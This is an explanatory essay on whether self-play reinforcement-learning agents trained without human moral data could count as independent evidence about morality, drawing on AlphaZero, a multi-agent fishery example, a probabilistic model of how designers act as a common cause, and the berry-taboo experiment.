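# Whether self-play agents trained without human moral data could serve as independent moral reasoners

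## The proposal and how self-play works

A language model learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. If five language models are asked whether it is wrong to torture an animal for fun, all five will very probably answer yes. Their agreement is weak evidence about morality. The models learned from largely the same books, news pages and forum threads, and companies then trained them further on human judges' ratings, so they would probably agree even if the shared opinion were mistaken.

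Other AI agents learn without reading anything. Each starts by acting at random in a simulated world, receives a numerical score for what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to score more. Suppose a population of such agents came to divide food evenly and punish theft. Their behaviour would resemble human morality, though nobody would have taught it to them, at least not in words. This might seem to be evidence about morality that is independent of human opinion, much as a detective gives more weight to a witness who has not talked to the others.

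A *moral witness*, in this sense, is a source whose agreement with a moral claim somebody offers as evidence that the claim is true. *Human moral data* means text, labels, ratings or demonstrations from which a system could learn what humans approve or condemn. That covers more than ethics books: a rater's thumbs-up counts, and so does a recording of people splitting a sum of money. The rules of chess do not. The proposal, then, is that agents trained without human moral data could be better moral witnesses than language models are. (Agents that begin self-play from a language model have already absorbed human moral data, so they are a different case.)

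### One training cycle in Go and chess

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical *reward*. The simulated world, or *environment*, consists of rules, resources, possible actions and what each agent can observe. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions. In self-play, the agent's partners and opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, so nobody has to supply expert opponents or examples of good play.

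The clearest examples of self-play come from board games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained the first versions of its Go program AlphaGo on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that skipped this stage and learned only from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. One cycle of AlphaZero's training works as follows.

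1. **Observe.** A neural network with adjustable parameters θ receives the position *s* as a stack of grids that mark where each side's pieces stand. It outputs a probability for every move, written **p**, and a single number *v*, its forecast of the result.

2. **Act.** Before each move the program runs 800 simulated continuations. These favour moves that the network rates as probable and promising and that the search has so far visited little. The visit counts yield a second, usually better set of move probabilities, **π**, and the program draws its move from them. It plays both sides in this way.

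3. **Receive reward.** No reward arrives during the game. At the end the rules determine the outcome *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.

4. **Update the policy.** The training procedure adjusts θ to reduce the loss *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖². The squared term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The middle term pulls the network's first impression of each move towards what the search concluded, and the final term keeps the parameters small.

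5. **Meet the updated partner.** The new parameters play the next games, again on both sides. AlphaGo Zero had a stricter rule here: a new version took over only if it beat the reigning best version by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero simply keeps one network and updates it continually.

The cycle works because looking ahead through search finds better moves than the network would pick on its own. The network learns to match the search's results, so the next search starts from a better network, and the opponent improves at the same pace. In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games generated by 5,000 specialised processors. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after about four hours, and the finished program lost none of the 100 games in their match.

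"Without human data" is a fair description of this training, but it covers less than it seems to. Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, a way of encoding the board and the moves, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much random exploration the program does), and a cut-off that scores very long chess and shogi games as draws. This information didn't include which moves were good, but it did determine what "good" would mean, and it came from people.

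### The same cycle in a shared world

Norms require more than one agent, so the relevant experiments use *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. The agents often face a *social dilemma*, in which each gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

In an invented fishery with five agents, each lands 10 fish a day if all of them hold back. An agent that overfishes lands 3 more, but it thins the stock so that every agent, itself included, loses 1. A lone overfisher ends up with 12 fish and the other four with 9 each. Overfishing leaves an agent 2 fish better off whatever the others do, but if all five overfish, each ends up with 10 + 3 − 5 = 8.

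Training follows the same steps as in Go, but the observations, actions and rewards are different. Each agent observes the water near its boat and perhaps the closest other boats. It then moves, casts a net or, if the designers allow it, fines a neighbour. Rewards arrive throughout the day instead of once at the end, and might be one point per fish. The update makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than the agent had learned to expect in that kind of situation, and less likely if it brought less. The agent then plays again with the others, which have also been learning.

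In Go this last step mostly means a stronger opponent, but in the fishery it can change which behaviour earns more reward. Early in training, overfishing earns more, so the agents learn to do it. Suppose that some agents, exploring at random, start to fine overfishers 3 fish each time. Overfishing now leaves an agent 1 fish worse off, and the policies drift away from it. If fining others only reduces an agent's reward, training will tend to remove the habit and overfishing will return. If the agent keeps the 3 fish, the habit can persist.

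If the behaviour persists, the fishery has a *norm*, which is a shared pattern of behaviour that a group maintains through expectation or punishment. A norm is not necessarily morally right, since the same process could sustain a habit of fining any agent whose boat is red.

### Why Go has a standard of success and morality has no agreed one

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games: whatever one player wins, the other loses. For finite games of this kind, game theory supplies a target that does not depend on anybody's taste. Write σ for one player's strategy, τ for the opponent's, and *z* for the first player's result. Then the game has a value

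*v\** = max over σ of min over τ of E[*z*] = min over τ of max over σ of E[*z*],

where E[*z*] is the expected result and strategies may include random choices. In words, there is a result that the first player can secure against any opponent, and the opponent can stop the first player from doing better. Most experts believe that for chess this result is a draw. Nothing guarantees that self-play reaches optimal strategies in practice, but anyone can check how far it has got by bringing in an outside opponent and counting the wins.

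This standard makes agreement between AlphaZero and human players informative. Silver and colleagues examined the twelve openings most popular among humans, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database. AlphaZero had discovered all twelve during self-play and had played them often. Since it had never seen a human game, it is reasonable to think better of those openings because of this agreement. The rules of chess influenced both AlphaZero and humans, but they also make an opening good or bad, so this shared influence does not weaken the evidence. In a simulated society, the designers write the rules, and few people would say that those rules make conduct right or wrong.

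In Go, a self-play agent's disagreement with human players can be as informative as its agreement. Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo Zero developed unconventional strategies. Human players had reason to study these strategies because they won games. If agents in a simulation let their weakest members starve, however, most observers would conclude that something had gone wrong with the simulation, and hardly anyone would revise their view of starvation. That reaction is probably sensible, but observers who would dismiss the agents' disagreement shouldn't give much weight to their agreement.

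The fishery's total catch can be measured, and a population that restrains itself catches more, but to use total catch as the standard of moral success is already to take a contested moral position. Five agents might reach a high total by driving one of the five off the water. Self-play agents were supposed to help answer questions such as whether that population has done better than a poorer and more equal one. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts at all, and those who think there are have no agreed procedure for determining them, as there is for determining who won a chess game. An agent's reward measures how well it is collecting reward. In Go that coincides with playing well, because the designers could copy the reward from the rules.

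What a self-play agent learns may also not transfer to new settings. AlphaZero's training method is general, but each trained network is specific to its game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Likewise, a policy that has learned restraint in one fishery may have learned nothing about restraint that applies elsewhere. An independent moral reasoner would have to be relevant to human life, where the resources, risks and other parties are different.

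### Silver's programme

Work on AI that learns without human data now has substantial funding. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argue that systems which imitate humans cannot get far beyond what humans know, and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They do not present this as a theory of ethics, but one of their arguments applies readily to ethics. They argue that an agent without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits, and one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago by appeal to God.

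An agent trained on the writing of an ancient slave-owning society would probably have defended slavery, and today's language models may be repeating moral errors that nobody has noticed yet. This is the best reason for wanting a moral reasoner trained without human moral data.

The remedy is harder to apply to morality. For physics, Silver and Sutton prescribe hypotheses, experiments and observation, because a false physical theory eventually leads to a false prediction. It is less clear what a false moral theory predicts. Observation can establish that slavery causes misery and perhaps that it slows an economy. But the observer has to assume that misery counts against an institution, and that the slave's misery counts as much as the owner's.

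Rewards raise a related difficulty because someone has to choose them. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment and not from a human expert's advance opinion of an action. Their examples include profit, exam results, energy consumption, "likes" and pleasure or pain. An agent that pursues profit will differ from one that avoids causing pain. Silver and Sutton also propose that users report how satisfied they are, and that these reports adjust the reward as the agent learns. This may be a good way to keep an agent useful, but it lets human approval back into training, so the agent could lose the independence that made it interesting as a source of moral evidence. They acknowledge in a footnote that learning from experience can include learning from humans, as it does for a dog. They add that earlier agents did not make the leap from simulations with precise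 rewards to reality, where rewards are many and seem ill-defined. An agent would have to make that leap to deal with moral questions.

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the programme at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes him describing its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it hired six senior people as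 "cofounders", four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

Its investors stress how little the system will take from people. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin promise an agent that learns without pre-training or imitation, only from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". But whoever builds that world has some idea of what it should teach. Kahn similarly explains that in reinforcement learning, the person who trains the model establishes the reward.

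In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, Silver said that simulation would show how such agents behave towards others, including lesser intelligences. This is a sensible safety measure because it could reveal that an agent exploits the weak before the agent is released. But it can show only how the agents behave under conditions the company has set, including whether weaker agents exist there at all and what the other agents lose by sparing them. If the agents treated the weak gently, that would be reassuring about the agents but would not yet be evidence that the weak deserve such treatment.

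### Three claims

Enthusiasm for self-taught moral agents tends to run together three claims that need different support.

The claim that agents develop norms is about behaviour, and experiments can test it directly. Researchers can look for a shared pattern, then check whether expectation or punishment keeps it in place. For instance, they can insert an agent that breaks the pattern and record what the others do. The claim can be true even if the agents have no concept of right and wrong, just as drivers who all keep to the left follow a norm whether or not they think driving on the right is immoral.

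**Agents make moral judgements.** This claim needs a different kind of evidence, because an agent that avoids theft may only be avoiding fines. The agent would have to treat theft as wrong even when no penalty follows, extend that judgement to cases unlike those in training, and distinguish harmful acts from acts that merely break local rules. It is not obvious where in a trained system to look for such a judgement. The nearest thing in AlphaZero is the number *v*, which forecasts the player's own result. In a reward-trained fishing agent, the corresponding number would forecast the agent's own future catch. A low value after stealing would therefore be a prediction that theft will reduce that catch, rather than a moral judgement.

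**Their judgements are independent evidence of moral truth.** To support this claim, one has to trace where the judgements came from and show that they would have been different had the moral truth been different. Showing that an agent makes moral judgements is not enough, because all of them could result from the world and the reward that people chose for it. The agents might not even need to make judgements. A defender of the proposal could say that an emergent norm is evidence of moral truth in the same way that a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. But a thermometer is reliable because there is a known connection between the mercury and the heat, and people can check it against other instruments. The defender would have to explain what connects a population of reward-seeking agents to the moral facts.

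## What independence requires

Two sources can be independent even if they have causes in common. A detective gives extra weight to a witness who has not talked to the others, even though the same robbery influenced all their accounts. If independence ruled out all common causes, two accurate sources could never be independent, because the facts influence both. So having some causes in common with humans does not by itself disqualify self-play agents as independent moral reasoners.

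The detective should worry about agreement that has some explanation other than the robbery. Suppose a camera recording establishes that the robber wore a red jacket. If hearing one witness say "red" still makes it more likely that the other said "red", something besides the jacket connects their reports. The witnesses may have talked, or the same street lamp may have made every jacket look red, which would spoil the evidence even if they had never met.

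Statisticians call the absence of any such connection *conditional independence*. Write C for a moral claim, H for the event that humans endorse it and A for the event that the agents endorse it. The two verdicts are conditionally independent if

P(A | H, C) = P(A | C) and P(A | H, not-C) = P(A | not-C).

The agents' verdict on a claim is independent of the human verdict if, once we fix whether the claim is true, knowing the human verdict doesn't help predict the agents'. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) contrast this with a cruder idea of independence, on which one opinion carries no information about another. Competent jurors' opinions usually aren't independent in the cruder sense. If one juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, and so the next juror is more likely to think so too. A correlation between human and agent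 verdicts therefore doesn't by itself rule out independence in the first sense.

### The designers as a common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *common cause principle*, published in 1956 after his death, is a general rule about such correlations. He argued that when two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is fixed.

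The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates the rule with Reichenbach's own example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant, which serves tainted food on 10% of nights. On those nights each falls ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights with probability 0.1, so each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. But once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill does not change the probability that the other is. In Reichenbach's term, the food *screens off* one illness from the other.

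The principle has disputed counterexamples. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, apparently without a common cause. So agreement is a reason to look for a common cause, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

Two events with two common causes generally remain correlated when one of the causes is held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who judge more leniently in sunny weather, so that their votes depend on both the weather and whether the defendant is innocent. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is shining, and therefore that the next juror will acquit as well.

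In a self-play experiment, the designers' values may play the part of the weather. The designers grew up among the people whose opinions the agents are supposed to confirm. The same upbringing, schooling and laws that shaped the public's verdict also shaped theirs. When the designers' values in turn shape the experiment's result, and so explain why it agrees with human opinion, they are a *designer common cause*. Their influence can reach the agents' verdict along four paths:

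- **Through the environment.** Designers who care about theft build a world in which food has owners and an agent can take what another has gathered. In a world without owners, no norm about theft could appear.
- **Through the reward.** Designers who dislike inequality may subtract points from an agent that has much more than its neighbours. Agents that learn to share are then collecting points for it.
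- **Through the learning procedure.** Designers choose who trains with whom and for how long. They also decide which runs to continue and which to abandon as failures.
- **Through the evaluation.** Someone has to decide that a certain pattern of movements counts as "sharing" or "punishing a thief". Here the designers' values can affect the verdict without affecting the agents at all.

Training without human moral data prevents human writing and ratings from shaping the agents' policies. It leaves these four other paths open, and any one of them is enough to produce agreement. In the invented fishery, the designers' rule about who keeps a fine could decide whether restraint lasted, even if their code never mentioned morality.

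A shared influence is harmless when it also determines the correct answer, as the rules of chess determine which openings are strong. A designer's dislike of inequality would determine whether inequality in a simulated society is bad only if it were bad *because* the designer disliked it.

### What one agreement is worth

A small model makes it possible to say how much damage a designer common cause does. Suppose that humans already endorse a moral claim, for example that a group should not let its weakest members starve. A population of self-play agents then comes to endorse it too. ("Endorse" is shorthand here for behaviour that evaluators read as support for the claim.) Three numbers describe the experiment:

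- *s* is the probability that the design merely reproduces the human view. If it does, the agents endorse the claim whether it is true or false. Call this a leak.
- *r* is the probability that the agents endorse the claim if there is no leak and the claim is true.
- *f* is the probability that they endorse it if there is no leak and the claim is false.

If the claim is true, the agents can come to agree with humans through a leak, which has probability *s*, or without one, which has probability (1 − *s*)*r*. If the claim is false, the probabilities are *s* and (1 − *s*)*f*. The *likelihood ratio* tells us how many times more probable the agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

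likelihood ratio = [*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. Suppose *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, which makes agents without a leak fairly reliable. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim, having already taken the human verdict into account, would update as follows.

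| Probability of a leak (*s*) | Likelihood ratio | 50% confidence becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | about 1.07 | about 52% |

A leak probability of 0.5 requires only a fairly small chance of a leak on each path. If each of the four paths has a 16% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

Better agents would not help much either. If agents always endorsed true claims (*r* = 1) and never endorsed false ones without a leak (*f* = 0), the formula would reduce to 1/*s*. Their endorsement would only double the odds at *s* = 0.5 and raise them by about a tenth at *s* = 0.9. Strong evidence from such an experiment therefore requires a low *s*.

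Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, analyses the same problem for a layperson who hears a second expert agree with a first. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if the figure is 40% whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong.

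The agents meet Goldman's condition whenever *s* is below 1 and *r* is above *f*, so a leaky experiment still provides weak evidence. The agents become perfect followers only at *s* = 1. The philosopher Zach Barnett reaches the same conclusion about that case. He argues that if we could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts only as much as one of their beliefs alone.

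If the agents instead reject a claim that humans endorse, there was no leak, since a leak would have made them endorse it. The ratio is then (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*) = 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, regardless of *s*, and 50% confidence falls to 20%. So an experiment that could barely confirm a human opinion might still provide strong evidence against it. In practice, a team that saw this result would probably suspect a bug, adjust the design and run the experiment again. Repeating this until the agents behave acceptably raises *s* to nearly 1.

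### Repeating the experiment

The obvious response to weak evidence is to collect more of it. Running a simulation again with a different random seed (the number that sets its chance events) costs little more than computing time. But if all the runs use one design, they leak together or not at all. The likelihood ratio for *n* runs that all endorse the claim is

[*s* + (1 − *s*)*rⁿ*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*fⁿ*].

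The next table again uses *s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. Its last column gives the probability that the design leaked, for an observer who initially gave the claim a 50% probability.

| Unanimous runs of one design | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | about 1.58 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 4 | about 1.41 | 83% |
| 10 | about 1.11 | 95% |

A second run that endorses the claim slightly strengthens the evidence for it, but a third cancels the gain, and ten unanimous runs are weaker evidence than one. Without a leak, agents would endorse even a true claim ten times in a row only about 11% of the time, because each run has a 20% chance of missing it. A leaky design produces ten endorsements every time, so each additional endorsement makes it more likely that the design is responsible.

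The ratio eventually falls as runs are added even when a leak is unlikely. At *s* = 0.01, it peaks at about 36 with four runs and drops to about 12 with ten. Ignoring the 1% chance of a leak would give a ratio of 4¹⁰ for ten runs, which is over a million.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. In their model, which draws on eyewitness experiments, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. Occasionally the police run a biased line-up, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and then 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.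 Gunn and colleagues see the same insight in ancient Jewish law, which required a court to acquit a defendant if it had unanimously condemned him to death.

Separate teams give stronger evidence if their leaks are independent. Four such teams each contribute a factor of 1.5, for a combined ratio of about 5.1 (1.5⁴), which raises 50% confidence to about 84%. That ratio is well above the 1.41 from four runs of one design, but only slightly above the 4 from a single experiment with no leak.

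Real teams may not be so independent. They read the same papers, borrow each other's simulation code and often come from similar backgrounds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the four teams' leaks have a single source, so that either all of them leak or none do, and a 50% chance that the leaks are independent. The combined ratio then falls from 5.1 to about 2.2. Having several teams is therefore not enough, and their designs would also have to differ in ways that could cause a leak.

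Nobody has measured this kind of dependence among self-play experiments. Researchers have measured it well among language models, because developers often use panels of them to grade other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the answer key. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions; independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

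Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges with the formula

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with *ρ* = 0.391 come out at 2.18. However many judges one adds at that level of correlation, the effective number cannot pass 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared two judges that were trained from the same base model and differed only in the random seed of their later training, which is closer to repeated runs of one design. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to the panel raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. Models from different companies can also make correlated errors. GPT-5.6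 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competitors and were right over 90% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three together equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

These figures don't carry over to self-play agents, which have no training text in common. The more serious problem is that the method doesn't carry over either. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues could count shared errors because they had an answer key. Nobody has one for contested moral claims, so researchers have to estimate *s* by examining the design and asking at each point what effect the designers' values could have had.

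A theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann shows that shared circumstances also limit how reliable a crowd can be. They call a problem "easy" if the circumstances in which people judge it make each person more likely to be right than wrong, and "hard" if the circumstances mislead them. In their model, as the crowd grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy, rather than certainty. If a simulation design makes each run more likely to be right than wrong on 70% of moral questions but misleads on the other 30%, the majority verdict of a million runs will still be wrong on that 30%.

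### Independence without tracking

If a team eliminates every leak, the agents' verdict does not depend on human opinion, and *s* is 0. The likelihood ratio is then *r*/*f*, but nothing so far guarantees that *r* is greater than *f*.

A source *tracks* the truth if it is more likely to endorse a claim when the claim is true than when it is false, which here means that *r* is greater than *f*. If *r* = *f*, the top and bottom of the original formula are equal, so the ratio is 1 whatever *s* is. For example, a coin that lands heads for "wrong" and tails for "permissible" has *r* = *f* = 0.5. It is useless as a guide to whether euthanasia is wrong, even though no human opinion has ever influenced it.

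Self-play agents could be as uninformative as the coin without looking random. In the fishery, agents fine overfishers if doing so increases their reward. Suppose it does in 90% of the worlds that a completely impartial designer might build, whether or not overfishing is wrong. Then *r* and *f* are both 0.9. The agents would agree with humans nearly every time, with no leak, but their agreement would be worthless as evidence about overfishing. Keeping human moral data out of training does not establish whether there is any reason to expect *r* to exceed *f*.

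Agreement among many sources that have never been in contact can seem to be evidence in itself, because it is hard to see what besides the truth could explain it. Philosophers have debated this about human witnesses. C. I. Lewis held in 1946 that agreement among rather unreliable witnesses can make their story highly probable, if each has at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence was enough, even without any initial credibility.

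The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a proof that favours Lewis, due to Michael Huemer and, in more general form, Erik Olsson. If a witness's report on its own leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness is equally likely to make the report whether the claim is true or false. If two such witnesses are conditionally independent, the probability that both make the report is the product of their separate probabilities, so it is also the same whether the claim is true or false. The joint report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. The same reasoning applies to any number of witnesses. Agreement between independent sources can amplify their credibility only if they already have some.

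Huemer later changed his mind about the proof's premises. He now thinks two witnesses are independent, in the ordinary sense, if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. With that definition and a weaker account of what it takes for a witness to lack credibility, agreement can sometimes create support. But the definition makes tracking the truth part of being independent. People may well mean this when they call a witness independent, and if so, it explains why agents trained without human moral data seem more impressive than they should. An agent could have read no human moral opinions and still not be independent in Huemer's sense.

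A source can also track the truth without being independent. If humans are right about most moral questions, a language model that repeats human opinion will also be right about most of them. Someone who knew nothing of human morality could learn a lot from it, but someone who already knows what humans think would learn nothing new. The proposal for self-play agents requires them to both track the truth and be independent. If *r* were lower than *f*, say because training rewarded exploitation, the agents' agreement with humans would be evidence against the claim.

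### What the model leaves out

The values 0.8 and 0.2 are only illustrations, and the model simplifies in several ways that affect its results.

The calculation assumes that a leaky design always produces the human view. If nine of ten runs endorse the claim, the one exception therefore proves that the design did not leak, and the likelihood ratio rises absurdly, from 1.11 for ten endorsements to 4⁸, or 65,536, for nine. More realistically, a leaky design would produce the human view most of the time. If it does so in 95% of runs, the ratio is about 1.85 for nine endorsements and about 1.18 for ten. Nine is still stronger evidence than ten, but the difference is too small to matter much.

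The model also assumes that, apart from the leak, runs of one design are independent. This is generous, since they all share the same simulated world. An arbitrary feature of that world, unrelated to anyone's values, such as how fast the fish breed, could push every run towards the same mistake.

Leaks in the model always favour the human view, but a designer might hold an unpopular opinion or overcorrect for a popular one. Leaks in the model are also equally likely whether the human view is true or false, but designers with some moral insight may be more likely to build in a claim when it is true. Coady makes a related objection to Goldman in *When experts disagree*, arguing that Goldman's argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle he draws from it about non-independent opinions does not hold in general. A follower's opinion might still count as evidence, because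 a follower who chose the guru with care gives us a reason to trust the guru. In the same way, agents that merely repeat their designers' values could pass on some evidence. But that evidence would come from the designers' judgement, and if we have already counted human opinion, we have probably counted most of it.

Finally, the model assumes that the claim is true or false regardless of what anyone concludes about it. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct answer as the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Some philosophers reject this assumption for ethics and hold that moral truth consists in what suitably placed people would agree on. On such a view, agreement among the right parties would help make a claim true, and the question would be whether self-play agents are among those parties.

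Philosophers who accept objective moral truths usually think that the basic ones could not have been otherwise. On this view, if cruelty is wrong, it is wrong in every possible world. "If the claim is false" then describes our uncertainty rather than another way the world could have been, as when a mathematician asks what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The model's arithmetic still holds, but *r* and *f* become harder to estimate. Experimenters can rerun the simulation with a different environment or reward, but they cannot change whether cruelty is wrong and see what the agents do. Anyone who claims that *r* is greater than *f* therefore has to support the claim by argument.

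## What designers put into the environment

Norms can only govern conduct that the simulated world makes possible. Agents in the invented fishery cannot speak or fall ill, so they could not come to condemn lying or to care for the sick. Before training begins, the designers choose what the agents need and how scarce it is, how agents can be harmed, which actions they can take, what they can see of one another, and which things in the world count as agents.

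Designers' choices about the environment rule out some norms and make others rewarding for the agents. Sometimes designers only set a problem and leave the agents to find a solution. In one well-known experiment, they come close to specifying the norm itself.

### A taboo on berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to explain why human societies enforce so many "silly rules", meaning rules that seem to serve no purpose, such as those about who may wear a skirt. They trained populations of 12 agents to forage in a small two-dimensional world, with eight agents playing in each 1,000-step episode. Each agent saw only the coloured pixels around it and started with no concept of a rule or a punishment.

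A berry earns 4 points. Berries come in 24 colours and grow back so fast that the agents hardly compete for them. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats earns 1 point instead of 4, so it loses 36 points over the next dozen berries. The agent has usually eaten many other berries before the poison takes effect, so it is hard to learn which one was responsible.

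Agents can also fire a "punishing beam". An agent that fires it loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. The designers can make a berry colour taboo, and an agent that eats a taboo berry is then marked with a colour that only the other agents can see. Hitting a marked agent earns the shooter 35 points, a net gain of 15, and removes the mark.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In one, no berry is taboo. In the "important rule" condition, the poisonous berry is taboo. In the "silly rule" condition, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo, with identical penalties.

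The time agents spent poisoned fell quickly with a taboo but did not fall without one, because those agents never learned to avoid the poison. After the initial learning, the group's total reward was also higher with the taboo, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The agents learned in a fixed order. They stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to eat fewer taboo berries, since an agent has little reason to comply until others punish reliably.

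Adding a pointless taboo also helped for a while. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations that had one taboo with 15 that had two. The populations with two taboos collected more reward in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022). The sixth-period difference is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Late in training, the populations with two taboos also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although they had twice as many kinds to avoid.

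The proposed explanation is that more taboos give agents more practice at punishing, since there are more violations to punish and chasing a violator takes the same skill whichever rule it broke. Among the populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). Among those with two, the correlation was weaker and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15).

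The preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), gives the same payoffs and test statistics but numbers the periods differently, which changes only the reported timing of the benefit. It places the benefit in the third to fifth periods, then labels the last of these results "6th".

The preprint also reports experiments that varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28, and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. Each change affected how much the extra taboo helped, but not in a steady way. The benefit was largest with eight players, the standard setting. So even the usefulness of silly rules depends on details of the world that seem morally unimportant.

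Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by putting each one alone in an empty room with a single berry and timing how long it took to eat it. The results separate the effect of a berry being harmful from the effect of the designers marking it, which usually go together.

| Berry | Harmful? | Taboo? | Do agents learn to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous, in the world without rules | Yes | No | No |
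| Poisonous, in the worlds with rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless taboo berry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other harmless berries | No | No | No |

In every row, the agents learn to avoid a berry only when it is taboo. Suppose the moral claim is "nobody should eat this berry", and that poison would make it true. Whether the agents learn to avoid a berry depends on whether the designers marked it, not on whether it is poisonous, so *r* and *f* in the earlier model are equal. The agents in the "important rule" condition avoid the harmful berry only because people who knew which berry was harmful had marked it.

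Köster and colleagues were studying how agents learn to enforce and comply with taboos, so none of this is a criticism of their experiment. They fixed the taboos in advance so that they could vary them, and they write that they "have not modeled the emergence of the rules themselves". They call this a clear limitation in the preprint. They also acknowledge that they did not show that punishment would evolve, since they gave the agents an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for it.

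That reward matters as much as the list of taboos. As in the invented fishery, agents are likely to keep punishing only if they gain points by it. If the reward were 15 points instead of 35, they would lose 5 points on every correct punishment. With the actual settings, an agent gains 4 points by eating the harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if punished, so eating it raises the agent's expected score only if the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11%.

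The designers also made guilt visible by having offenders in the berry world turn a different colour, which always identifies them correctly. In human communities, many violations happen in private, and people often disagree about who broke a rule. Norms about fair trials, false accusation or mercy towards someone who ate the berry by mistake have no obvious way to arise in the berry world.

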